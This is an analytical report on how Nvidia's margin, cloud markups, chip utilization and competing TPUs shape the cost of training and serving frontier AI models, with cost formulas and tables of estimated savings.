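# How accelerator pricing affects the cost and pace of frontier AI scaling

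## What makes up the price of training compute?

Accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic behind AI models. Developers train their largest models on many thousands of them, most of which come from Nvidia, an American company with a gross margin of about 75%. This means that about $25 of every $100 buyers pay Nvidia covers the direct cost of making its products. Frontier labs, the developers that train models at or near the highest level of capability, have improved those models in large part by spending more on computing power ("compute") each year. Lower Nvidia prices could have sped up that progress, but only if the savings reached the labs and there were more chips to buy. Judging whether these conditions hold requires knowing something about what labs are paying for.

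### Where the money goes

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a set of estimates from a research institute that tracks AI's inputs. They rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and others. Their compute spending therefore goes first to cloud companies, which have to cover buildings, electricity, technicians and loan interest before they make a profit.

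The cloud company's biggest purchase is servers full of accelerators. Nvidia, for example, designs its accelerators but owns no chip factory. It pays the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make the processors, and it buys high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC in turn buys from suppliers such as ASML, which builds the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Each of these companies charges more than its costs.

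The companies in the supply chain divide the profit differently from year to year. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (August 2026), Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said that memory makers earned nothing on AI memory in 2023 and now capture far more than TSMC, because they have raised prices quickly and TSMC has raised them slowly. He also said that the labs sold their models' output below cost until about a year earlier, and have since begun to earn large margins on it. A price cut by Nvidia would therefore not necessarily reach the labs. A cloud company with more customers than capacity could keep the difference, or the memory makers could take it by charging Nvidia more. Economists call the share of a price change that reaches the final buyer "pass-through".

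Gross margin is also a poor measure of how far a price could fall, because Nvidia pays its engineers and funds the design of its next chip out of that 75%. Only the part economists call rent could disappear without harming supply. Rent in this sense is unrelated to renting a chip by the hour; it means profit beyond what a seller needs to keep supplying and developing the product. It is harder to observe than gross margin because nobody publishes the lowest profit at which Nvidia would keep supplying and developing chips as it does now.

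The broadest measure of a buyer's cost is total cost of ownership, the yearly cost of running compute, including chips, buildings, power and financing. The industry often counts compute by the electrical power it draws, and Patel puts the base cost at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt per year.

### Cost per effective FLOP

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as a single multiplication, and the training compute of a model is the total number of FLOP its training took. Manufacturers advertise the peak rate at which a chip can perform them. Real training runs fall well short of it, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Utilization is the share of the peak that a run achieves. What a developer pays for each operation actually performed is then

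$$\text{cost per effective FLOP} = \frac{\text{cost per chip-hour}}{\text{peak FLOP per hour} \times \text{utilization}}$$

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses this relation to convert FLOP into dollars for two Chinese developers. It assumes they use Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. The H800's peak is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or about 3.6 × 10^18 per hour. The paper assumes a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and a utilization of 15% to 35%. At $2.00 and 25%, the chip performs about 0.9 × 10^18 useful operations in an hour, so 10^18 FLOP costs about $2.25. Across the full ranges, that cost varies more than fourfold for the same chip, from about $1.20 to $5.60.

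Patel's cost per megawatt gives a rough figure for a newer chip, the GB300. If each GB300 draws about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the rack and cooling, compute at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt-year costs $2.30 to $3.40 per chip-hour. Assuming a peak of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second at the same numerical precision, and 25% utilization, 10^18 FLOP cost $1.00 to $1.50. The GB300 probably costs more per hour than the H800 but less per operation, so comparing the cost of compute on different chips requires their peak speed and utilization as well as their hourly price.

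Utilization matters as much as the hourly price. Raising it from 20% to 40% halves the cost per effective FLOP, just as halving the hourly price would. Utilization also depends on the kind of training. Denain and Wu assume a much lower rate for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns from their scores, because so much of the work is generating text. A lab that shifts its training toward reinforcement learning therefore pays more per effective FLOP, even if hourly prices stay the same.

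### Buying, renting and wearing out

A lab that buys its chips pays for them up front and still owns them when training ends. Charging the full purchase price to one model would overstate that model's cost, so analysts amortize the price, spreading it over the chips' working life and charging each run for the part it uses up. Chips seldom break, so they lose value mainly because better ones come out.

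Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, built their estimates on that idea. They took the rate at which chips were improving per dollar, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year (a factor of about 1.38), and let the value of an existing chip fall at the same rate. A chip one year old is then worth 72% of its original price. For a run that starts *t* years after the chip came out, the charge per chip is approximately

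$$\text{price} \times 10^{-0.14t} \times \frac{\text{hours used}}{8{,}760} \times 0.32$$

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss (0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10). Price here means the installed price. On their estimates the rest of the server multiplies the cost of a bare chip by about 1.64, and the network between servers multiplies the result by about 1.23, so a chip costs about twice its own price by the time it is running in a cluster. Suppose a $30,000 chip, $60,000 installed, goes to work at one year old for 100 days. The run uses up about $3,900 of its value, or $1.60 an hour, before electricity.

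The two ways of counting can differ by a factor of 20. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $800 million to acquire, while the amortized cost of the final training run, including energy, was $40 million. The amortized figure is closer to what the model cost, but a company had to raise the full acquisition cost, or persuade a cloud partner to raise it, before it could train such a model.

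Renting turns these costs into an hourly rate, but someone still has to buy the equipment. Patel says this constrains the market, because a typical cloud company signs a customer first, then uses that customer's commitment to borrow the money to build. He puts servers and networking alone at $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, which is about three to five years of revenue at the base rental cost. If a chip lost its commercial value sooner than that, the lender would be in trouble.

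Rental prices can also diverge from costs. SpaceX built capacity before it had a customer and then, Patel says, leased it to Anthropic and Google at $25 million to $40 million per megawatt, two to three times the usual rate. Nvidia's prices cannot explain this markup, which went to whoever had finished capacity when others were short of it. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by a private-market research firm, Anthropic blamed a fall in its operating margin in the third quarter of 2026 mainly on $5 billion of higher-cost short-term compute.

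### What training cost up to 2023

To measure how fast the cost of frontier training was rising, Cottier and colleagues selected 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release, and matched them to a database of 142 hardware prices. The amortized cost of hardware and energy for the final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. As a check, they also multiplied chip-hours by cloud rental prices, which gave growth by a factor of 2.5 a year and costs about twice as high on average. They attribute the difference in costs to developers owning their hardware or negotiating private deals. It probably also arises because rental prices cover the building and financing, which their amortized figure excludes.

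Google used its TPUs and rented them out but did not sell them in the period studied, so their price had to be estimated. The study used the geometric mean of the chip's estimated manufacturing cost and the price of a comparable GPU. For the fourth-generation TPU, these were about $2,200 and $12,100. The gap roughly shows how much the result depends on whether a developer pays manufacturing cost or market price. Without the models trained on TPUs, the estimated growth in cost rises to about 3 times a year.

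On average, accelerators made up 44% of the amortized cost of a final training run. The rest of the server accounted for 29%, the network between servers 17% and energy 9%. Including buildings and financing in the total would shrink all these shares somewhat. The shares also don't separate out how much of each part is Nvidia's profit.

For four models (GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra), the study also included the cost of experiments, failed attempts and pay. Research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total, including share awards, hardware for 47% to 64% and energy for 2% to 6%. If chips were about half of the hardware bill, they made up something like a quarter to a third of the development cost. Salaries have since become a smaller share of spending, and the price of compute matters more to a lab now than it did when GPT-4 was new. Using press reports of Anthropic's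 2025 accounts, Epoch AI estimates that compute of all kinds made up $6.8 billion of $9.7 billion in expenses, or 70%, leaving 30% for staff and everything else.

The trend implied that a final training run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027, and it has held up reasonably well. Patel says that Anthropic trained Mythos, one of its strongest models, on less than 200 megawatts for about two months before reinforcement learning. At his base cost, that comes to at most $330 million to $500 million. Growing 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4's $40 million, the trend reaches about $500 million in early 2026, though it uses a narrower definition of cost.

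### What labs use compute for

Final training runs, which produce the models that developers release, take a small part of the budget. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to final runs. The rest went to smaller-scale experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The share for final runs was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, based on figures the two Chinese developers disclosed when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Because experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations performed than of the money spent.

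The price of compute affects a lab's whole research programme, and affects the final training run mostly through that programme. OpenAI could have doubled its spending on final runs in 2024 by cutting its other research computing by about a tenth. It chose not to, which suggests that chip prices did not determine the size of its largest run. Patel gives other reasons why a lab with gigawatts at its disposal trains on 200 megawatts: it is hard to gather enough chips at one site or coordinate several sites, and more reinforcement learning does not always make a better model.

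Labs also need compute to serve users (inference). Patel puts the leading labs' split at 50% research, 10% development (the actual training of models) and 40% inference. By his figures, development is a sixth of the compute not used for inference, a little above the OpenAI figure for 2024.

Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), which covers the company's filing for its share sale in October 2026. An estimated less than a third of that went to serving customers. A calculation from gross margin gives a similar share. SemiAnalysis puts Anthropic's gross margin on inference at 85%, according to *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书* (许), a Chinese account of the firm's discussion of the filing. Inference would therefore have cost 15% of revenue. Sacra's quarterly figures give revenue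 of $16.3 billion for the half-year, which puts the cost of inference at $2.4 billion, or 27% of the compute bill.

| Developer and period | Research and training | Serving users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about 60% | about 40% | Epoch AI |
| Leading labs, August 2026 | 60% | 40% | Dwarkesh Podcast |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most | under a third | Downing |

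Patel's figure of 40% for inference therefore looks too high for Anthropic in 2026, although it matches 2025. He expected the labs to give customers a falling share of compute even as each megawatt of inference earned more, because they would value better models above the extra revenue.

### How fast training compute is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. Growth in compute is the product of growth in spending and growth in FLOP per dollar. Spending grew 2.4 times a year and FLOP per dollar 1.38 times, which multiply to only 3.3, so the published estimates do not quite fit together. Part of the gap comes from the samples, since the cost data run from 2016 to 2023 and cover more than language models. Part comes from the FLOP-per-dollar figure, which measures arithmetic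 on 32-bit numbers. Cottier and colleagues left out the gain from developers' move to shorter number formats, which let a chip do more operations per second. On any of these figures, larger budgets contributed more to the growth in compute than hardware did, and a cheaper Nvidia chip would raise FLOP per dollar only once.

It is less certain that training compute is still growing fivefold a year. As of mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch was for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and came out in July 2025. At the GB300 cost above, Patel's description of Mythos implies roughly 3 × 10^26 FLOP before reinforcement learning. Neither figure shows the fivefold increase the trend would predict for the past year. However, the Mythos figure is a crude conversion from a spoken estimate, Anthropic trains on several kinds of chip, and labs may have finished larger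 runs without disclosing them.

The computing fleets behind the training runs are still growing. The power OpenAI uses for compute tripled in each of the last two years, from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew faster, about 17-fold over the same period, or four times a year, because newer chips do more per watt. The supply of new chips has grown more slowly. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimate that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5 times a year since 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic have outpaced that by taking a larger share of the industry's output. Patel estimates their share at about 30% of the capacity added in 2026 and perhaps 40% to 50% in 2027.

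## How much of the cost of compute is Nvidia's margin?

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, so its gross profit was about $87 billion. Its gross margin was 75.5% in fiscal 2025 and 71.3% in fiscal 2026 (its fiscal years end in late January). About half of the drop between those years came from a $4.5 billion charge on the H20, a chip for the Chinese market whose sale the US government had restricted.

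Nvidia expects a lower margin in the coming year. On its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), in August, finance chief Colette Kress told investors that the margin would fall to a low of 71% to 72% in the quarter ending in January 2027, then settle at 72% to 73% in the following fiscal year. The November outlook, reproduced in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), kept the forecast of 71% to 72%. Kress attributed the decline to memory prices. The lower margin will not make Nvidia's products cheaper, because it comes from higher costs. At a 71.5% margin, the direct cost behind $100 of sales is $28.50, up 14% from $25 at a 75% margin. Buyers will pay more from early 2027, because Nvidia has raised its prices to recover part of the increase.

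Nvidia's margin on the chip alone is higher than its company-wide margin of 75%. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the margin on the B200, from the previous Blackwell generation, at about 80%, which implies a price of around $32,000. Memory accounts for $2,900 of the production cost, advanced packaging for $1,100, and the processor itself for less than 15%. The estimate covers the accelerator module but not the server and rack around it. Nvidia also sells those, along with switches and cables, and probably earns a lower margin on them because they contain more parts made by other companies. The company-wide margin is the better figure for a data center, since the buyer of a large cluster usually pays for the whole rack.

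### Nvidia's share of a data center

Analysts usually express the cost of a data center per gigawatt of power capacity. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports a breakdown by Stacy Rasgon of the research firm Bernstein. He estimated that a gigawatt site filled with Nvidia's GB200 racks costs about $35 billion. Each rack costs $5.9 million, including $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for physical infrastructure such as generators, transformers and cooling. Nvidia's accelerators (GPUs) make up 39% of the total cost, networking about 13%, and ordinary processors (CPUs) about 3%.

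Rasgon estimated that Nvidia's gross profit was about 29% of total spending, assuming a gross margin of roughly 70%. This implies that about 41% of the spending goes to Nvidia. GPUs account for only 39%, so the estimate appears to include some of the other equipment Nvidia sells. Nvidia's gross profit is about $10 billion per gigawatt. The foundry that makes the GPUs receives about $1.1 billion in revenue, from which it must still pay its costs.

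SemiAnalysis's figures from late 2025 are higher in dollars. They put Nvidia's products at $22 billion per gigawatt, out of $34 billion for all the computing equipment and about $50 billion with buildings and infrastructure. Nvidia's share is then 44%, and its gross profit at a 75% margin is 33% of the total. So although the two firms disagree by $15 billion about what a gigawatt costs, they nearly agree about Nvidia's share of it. (Cottier and colleagues also arrived at 44% for accelerators in training runs up to 2023, but that is a coincidence. They counted chips alone and left out buildings.)

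Some sources put Nvidia's margin at about 25% of data center cost, while a 44% share of that cost and a 75% gross margin give a third. The lower figure probably uses net profit, which is what remains after research, overheads and tax. Nvidia's net profit was 56% of its revenue in the quarter to October 2025, and 56% of 44% is 25%. Counting only the GPUs gives a similar 27%, using Bernstein's figures of a 39% share of cost and a 70% gross margin. Neither is wrong, but only the one-third figure measures how much of a buyer's money goes to Nvidia beyond the direct cost of the product.

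These estimates all describe Blackwell or its contemporaries. Nvidia began shipping the next generation, Vera Rubin, in August 2026, and Nvidia's share of the cost of a data center may be much larger with these chips. On the August call, Kress put Nvidia's "revenue opportunity" per gigawatt at $18 billion for Hopper (the generation before Blackwell), $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin. Jensen Huang, then chief executive, put the full cost of a gigawatt at about $60 billion, so Nvidia's revenue from Vera Rubin would be about two thirds of the total.

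That is best read as a ceiling, because it assumes that a customer buys everything Nvidia offers, including its CPUs, several kinds of network equipment and the Groq chips it sells for fast inference, which a training cluster doesn't need. Huang acknowledged that customers can choose which of these to buy. Nvidia's Blackwell figure is more consistent with the outside estimates, since $25 billion is 42% to 50% of the $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt that Nvidia quoted in 2025. A reasonable central figure is 44% for most of the compute in use today, and somewhere between 44% and two thirds for Vera Rubin.

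### From purchase price to yearly cost

A building outlasts several generations of chips. Nvidia's equipment therefore takes up a larger part of what compute costs per year than of what it costs to build. To compare the two on the same footing, analysts multiply each purchase by an annual charge factor, the yearly payment that would recover one dollar of investment, with a return, over the life of the asset:

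$$\text{factor} = \frac{r}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}$$

where *r* is the yearly return that investors require and *n* is the asset's life in years.

Epoch AI's 2026 model covers a one-gigawatt data center that a large US cloud company owns and operates. It calculates annual costs by multiplying the upfront cost of servers and networking by 0.24 and that of facilities by 0.13. A billion dollars of servers therefore costs $240 million a year, and a billion dollars of building costs $130 million. At a return of 6% to 10%, these factors correspond to a life of five or six years for servers and networking and roughly eleven to fifteen years for facilities.

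Applying those factors to SemiAnalysis's capital costs gives the yearly costs below. The electricity line uses Epoch AI's inputs: 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, average use of 71% of capacity, and an extra 14% for cooling and other overheads.

| Per gigawatt | Capital cost ($bn) | Annual factor | Yearly cost ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's products | 22 | 0.24 | 5.28 |
| Other computing equipment | 12 | 0.24 | 2.88 |
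| Buildings and infrastructure | 16 | 0.13 | 2.08 |
| Electricity | – | – | 0.59 |
| Total | 50 | | 10.83 |

Nvidia's share rises from 44% of the capital cost to 49% of the yearly cost. The increase is modest because other companies' servers and network gear wear out just as fast, and because the yearly cost also includes electricity. Including maintenance, staff and taxes would lower the share by about two percentage points for each $0.5 billion they add per year.

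Nvidia's share of the cost is about 54% if the chips stay useful for three years and about 46% if they stay useful for seven.

Epoch AI's total is lower than the one in the table, at $8.5 million per megawatt a year, or $8.5 billion for the gigawatt, so it must assume cheaper equipment or buildings than SemiAnalysis did. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost at about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven, which implies that the servers and networking cost roughly $25 billion to $30 billion. If Nvidia supplies the same fraction of them as in SemiAnalysis's figures, its share of Epoch AI's yearly cost is between 46% and 55%. This range is a rough inference from rounded numbers, but it includes the 49%.

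These are all shares of the owner's cost, but frontier labs mostly rent their compute. When SpaceX leased capacity at $25 million to $40 million per megawatt, Nvidia's $5.28 million was 13% to 21% of what the tenant paid, and Nvidia's gross profit was 10% to 16%. The more a cloud company charges above its costs, the smaller Nvidia's margin is as a share of the lab's bill.

### What a lower margin would save

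Suppose Nvidia accepted a lower margin on the same products. Its price is its direct cost divided by one minus its margin, so a product that costs $25 to make sells for $100 at a 75% margin and for $50 at a 50% margin. If the margin falls from *m* to *m′*, the new price is (1 − *m*)/(1 − *m′*) of the old one. Multiplying the price cut by Nvidia's share of total cost, *s*, gives the saving as a fraction of that total:

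$$\text{saving} = s \times \left[1 - \frac{1-m}{1-m'}\right]$$

With *s* = 0.44 and *m* = 0.75, cutting the margin to 50% saves 0.44 × 0.5, or 22% of the capital cost. Cutting it to zero saves 0.44 × 0.75, or 33%. The table repeats the calculation for other margins and the other two values of *s*. It also converts the saving on yearly cost into extra compute. For example, a 25% saving lets the same budget buy 1/(1 − 0.25) times as much compute, or about a third more.

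| New gross margin | Cut in Nvidia's price | Saving on capital cost (*s* = 0.44) | Saving on yearly cost (*s* = 0.49) | Extra compute for the same yearly budget | Saving on capital cost, all-Nvidia Vera Rubin site (*s* = 2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 7% | 8% | 9% | 11% |
| 60% | 38% | 17% | 18% | 23% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 22% | 25% | 32% | 33% |
| 25% | 67% | 29% | 33% | 49% | 44% |
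| 0% | 75% | 33% | 37% | 58% | 50% |

Cutting Nvidia's margin from 75% to 50% would deliver two thirds of the saving from cutting it to zero. Equipment with direct costs of $1 sells for $4 at a 75% margin, $2 at 50% and $1 at zero. Even with no margin, the owner of today's equipment would still pay nearly two thirds of the old yearly cost, which covers the buildings, the electricity, other suppliers' equipment and Nvidia's direct costs, including the profits of TSMC and the memory makers.

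Bernstein's analysis offers a check on the formula. Rasgon calculated that if the accelerators carried a margin of about 50% instead of 70%, the same capital would buy nearly 19% more racks. That means a 16% lower cost per rack, which matches the formula when *s* is 0.40, very close to the share implied by Bernstein's other figures. Investing.com also describes the 19% as a saving in total capital cost, but this fits less well because it would need a share of nearly 48%.

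The formula makes three assumptions that might not hold: that the buyer wants the same equipment, that Nvidia's suppliers don't raise their prices when Nvidia cuts its own, and that the cloud company passes the whole saving on to the lab. It also applies only to compute that runs on Nvidia's chips, which is the smaller part for some labs. Patel, Xie and Nishball wrote in *TPUv7* (2025) that most of the training and inference infrastructure behind Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus and Google's Gemini 3 consisted of Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. If Nvidia's margin were 50%, a lab that spends half its compute budget on Nvidia hardware would save about 12% of its yearly compute cost, or more if the sellers of the other chips cut their prices too.

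### How much of the margin is rent?

Nvidia could not sell at a gross margin of zero for long, because its gross profit also pays for research and software. How far its price could realistically fall depends on how much of the margin is economic rent, meaning profit beyond what Nvidia needs to keep developing and supplying chips.

Nvidia's accounts for the quarter to July 2026 allow a rough estimate (Nvidia, 2026). Of every $100 in sales, $25 covered direct costs. Another $7.30 went to research and development, including pay for the engineers who maintain CUDA, the software platform on which most AI developers program Nvidia's chips. Selling and administration took $1.40, which left $66 in operating profit.

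Some of the $66 is a normal return on capital, without which investors would put their money elsewhere. Nvidia had $229 billion of shareholders' equity on its balance sheet. A 10% annual return on that equity is $5.7 billion a quarter, or $6 of each $100 in sales. A more generous allowance, 15% on all $320 billion of Nvidia's assets, is about $12 of each $100. The higher figure includes some double counting, because about $94 billion of the assets are stakes in other companies, which earn their own returns. However, the balance sheet includes almost none of the value of Nvidia's two decades of research, arguably its most productive asset. Subtracting a normal return in this range leaves $54 to $60 of each $100 in sales.

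Nvidia also carries a risk that its ordinary costs don't include, because it orders chips, memory and manufacturing capacity long before customers pay for the finished product. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's November filing, these supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. If demand for AI collapsed, Nvidia would owe money for parts it could not sell. The H20 charge was a small loss of this kind.

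There is no agreed way to price this risk, so these odds are only illustrative. A one-in-twenty chance each year of losing half the commitments would cost about $10 billion a year on average, and a one-in-ten chance of losing all of them would cost $39 billion. These costs equal $2 to $8 of each $100 in sales, based on the October quarter's revenue.

With that allowance, the rent is between $45 and $58 of each $100. Nvidia could sell the same product for $42 to $55 and still cover its research, returns to investors and risks. Its gross margin at those prices would be about 40% to 55%, so the 50% row of the table above is close to a realistic floor. At the prices in the rows below 40%, Nvidia would probably spend less on its next chip. Removing all the rent would cut a data center's capital cost by 20% to 26%, or its yearly cost by 22% to 28%.

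Even this may overstate the rent. Estimating it during a boom means treating the boom's revenue as permanent. Nvidia's research budget grew 64% in the year to July 2026, but its revenue grew 106%, so research fell from 9.2% of sales to 7.3%. If revenue halved and Nvidia kept its engineers, research would be nearly 15% of sales. Today's profit is also partly a reward for risk. Nvidia spent years building software for AI before there was much of a market, and other chip companies spent heavily and got little back. Investors weigh the chance of failure against what a winner can earn, so they would be less willing to fund the next such company if winners could earn only a normal return.

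This second argument supports letting Nvidia earn large profits at some point better than it supports any particular margin now. Nvidia has already made those early investments, and future chips depend on whether it and its rivals expect enough profit to keep investing. Nvidia's use of its money suggests that the current margin is well above what that requires. In the October quarter, it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share repurchases, which was about three times its operating expenses of $9.2 billion and $24 of every $100 its customers paid.

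## What do rival chips show about prices under competition?

Nvidia's accounts suggest that it could charge about half as much and still fund its research and reward its investors. They don't show whether competition would push prices down that far. Chips that already compete with Nvidia's, above all Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), provide better evidence. Google designs these accelerators with the chip company Broadcom. It has used them for its own work since 2016 and now sells and rents them to other AI developers. Those developers pay for similar manufacturing, memory and electricity, but not for Nvidia's margin.

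### What TPUs cost Google and Anthropic

In November 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, cost Google about 44% less per chip to own and run than a chip in a GB200 server. Outside customers also pay Google's margin, and their estimated cost per chip was up to 30% below the GB200's and about 41% below that of the GB300, a later Blackwell system with more memory. These figures come from a model of the supply chain rather than from invoices.

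Google's 44% saving is too large to come from avoiding Nvidia's margin alone, since removing all of that margin would cut the yearly cost of an Nvidia-based data center by about 37%. Part of the difference is that Ironwood's peak speed is about 10% below the GB200's. Per peak FLOP, Google's saving is 38%. But Google reaches that figure after paying Broadcom a high margin, so it must also save through design. For example, it wires each TPU directly to six neighbors, which requires fewer network switches than Nvidia's approach.

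The same adjustment reduces the outside customer's saving from 30% to 22% per peak FLOP. Nvidia would have to cut its prices by about 45% to match that, which would leave it with a gross margin of about 55%.

Anthropic's deal with Google for about a million TPUs, announced in October 2025, gives an idea of actual prices. Broadcom sells 400,000 of them to Anthropic in finished racks for about $10 billion, or $25,000 per chip. Bernstein estimates that the computing hardware in a GB200 rack, which holds 72 GPUs, costs $3.4 million, or $47,000 per GPU. Anthropic rents the other 600,000 TPUs through Google's cloud for an estimated $1.60 an hour each. That implies about $2.70 an hour for a GB300, within the range of $2.30 to $3.40 calculated from Patel's cost per megawatt. Anthropic probably got unusually good terms, since Patel and colleagues put its price at the lower end of those they had heard.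 A smaller customer should expect to save less.

### How much depends on utilization

The largest saving in the analysis is for training. Patel and colleagues estimated that Anthropic pays about 52% less per effective FLOP on rented TPUs than it would on GB300 systems. They assumed that Anthropic achieves 40% utilization on TPUs, against 30% on Nvidia's chips. The two systems would cost the same if Anthropic managed only 19% on TPUs, so a peak FLOP on a TPU must cost 19/30, or 63%, of what it costs on a GB300. The relative cost of an effective FLOP is then

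$$0.63 \times \frac{30\%}{\text{utilization on TPUs}}$$

The table shows the results of this formula at several levels of utilization, and the comparison with the GB200 based on the 22% saving per peak FLOP.

| Utilization on Ironwood | Cost per effective FLOP against GB300 at 30% | Cost per effective FLOP against GB200 at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | the same | 23% higher |
| 25% | 24% lower | 7% lower |
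| 30% | 37% lower | 22% lower |
| 35% | 46% lower | 33% lower |
| 40% | 52% lower | 42% lower |

At equal utilization, the saving over the GB300 is 37%. The other 15 percentage points come from the assumption that Anthropic uses TPUs more efficiently than it would use GPUs.

That assumption is plausible for Anthropic. It employs compiler experts who used to work at Google, and Nvidia's advertised peak is hard to reach. In tests designed to run chips as fast as possible, Nvidia's Hopper chips reached about 80% of their advertised peak and Blackwell chips between 70% and 80%, because they can't draw enough power to hold their top clock speed. If a TPU could sustain its full advertised rate, software that achieved 30% of the advertised peak on a Blackwell chip limited to three quarters of that peak would achieve 40% on the TPU. This is the favorable case, though. Google's best software tools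 were not available to outsiders in 2025, and a lab without Anthropic's expertise could lose much of the saving.

The gap between advertised and actual speed is larger for chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs. In similar tests, AMD's MI300 chips reached 50% to 70% of their peak speed. At 60%, an MI300 has to cost 25% less per advertised FLOP than a Hopper chip to match its price per FLOP achieved.

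### Measured results from 2026

*TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, September 2026) presents the first published third-party tests of what it costs to serve an AI model to users on Ironwood. The tests ran Qwen3.5 397B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, using 8-bit numbers on every chip. At 100 tokens per second for each user (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), a million tokens cost $0.181 on Ironwood, $0.222 on Nvidia's B200 and $0.276 on its B300.

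How much Ironwood saves depends on how fast users need their answers:

| Operating point | Ironwood's cost per token against B200 | Against B300 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per second per user | 34% lower | 49% lower |
| 100 tokens per second per user | 19% lower | 34% lower |
| 20-second median response | 8% lower | 25% lower |
| 30-second median response | higher | lower |

The largest savings come with a delay. At the slowest setting in the table, users waited an average of 5.4 seconds for the first token on Ironwood, 3.8 seconds on the B200 and 2.4 seconds on the B300.

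Ibarra and colleagues measured the chips' speed but modelled their hourly cost. The published ratios imply about $1.21 an hour for an Ironwood chip that the customer owns, $1.73 for a B200 and $2.26 for a B300. At 20 tokens per second per user, the two Nvidia chips processed almost the same number of tokens, so the B300's owner paid about 30% more for features this test hardly used. The B200 is therefore the fairer comparison for isolating the effect of Nvidia's margin.

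The hourly price used in a comparison can reverse the result. According to Patel and colleagues, an earlier benchmark by Artificial Analysis found that the previous TPU delivered a fifth as much per dollar as Nvidia's GPUs. The benchmark used Google's list price of $2.70 an hour, which they said no major customer pays, and software that had been available for only a couple of months.

The 2026 test provides little direct evidence about the cost of training, which depends more on arithmetic and less on memory speed than serving does. It also covered only one model. Nvidia's chips remain cheaper to use with 4-bit numbers, which somewhat lower the quality of a model's answers and which Ironwood can't process natively. In the middle of the speed range, a GB300 system that used one group of chips to process prompts and another to generate answers also delivered about 30% more per dollar than Ironwood,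 whose public software didn't yet support that arrangement well. SemiAnalysis is helping to improve that software, so it is not entirely impartial.

### Why competition removes only part of the margin

A TPU customer avoids Nvidia's margin but pays Broadcom's high margin on the processor, the most expensive part of the system, and Google's margin on renting out the finished machine. By Patel and colleagues' figures, Google saves 44% compared with the GB200 and its customers save 30%. Google therefore keeps almost a third of the saving, through a markup of about 25% over its own cost. In the 2026 test, a chip-hour cost Google $1.03, and the markup for customers who buy their TPUs was smaller, at about 17%.

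Economists call this double marginalization: two companies in a supply chain each add a markup, and the customer pays both. Suppose a system has direct costs of $25. Nvidia sells it for $100. If Broadcom took a 50% margin on an equivalent system, Google would pay $50, and if Google then kept 20% of the final price, its customer would pay $62.50. The combined gross margin would still be 60%. (The 50% is only illustrative, and Broadcom earns its margin mainly on the processor rather than on the whole system.)

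Google also has no reason to base its prices on its own costs, because it only has to undercut Nvidia by enough to make switching worthwhile. Nvidia's fourfold markup leaves plenty of room for that. Today's TPU prices therefore depend partly on Nvidia's. If Nvidia cut its prices, Google would have to cut too or lose customers, so TPU prices would probably be lower in a more competitive market.

Part of Broadcom's margin compensates it for risk. Epoch AI reports that investors led by the asset manager Apollo committed $34.5 billion of debt to buy more than a gigawatt of TPU systems, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom backs $30 billion of that debt. The debt per gigawatt is close to the $34 billion that SemiAnalysis estimated in late 2025 for all the computing equipment in an Nvidia-based data center, which makes a large saving from TPUs seem unlikely. However, the debt may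 cover faster chips and more expensive memory than that estimate assumed, and the systems may total well over a gigawatt.

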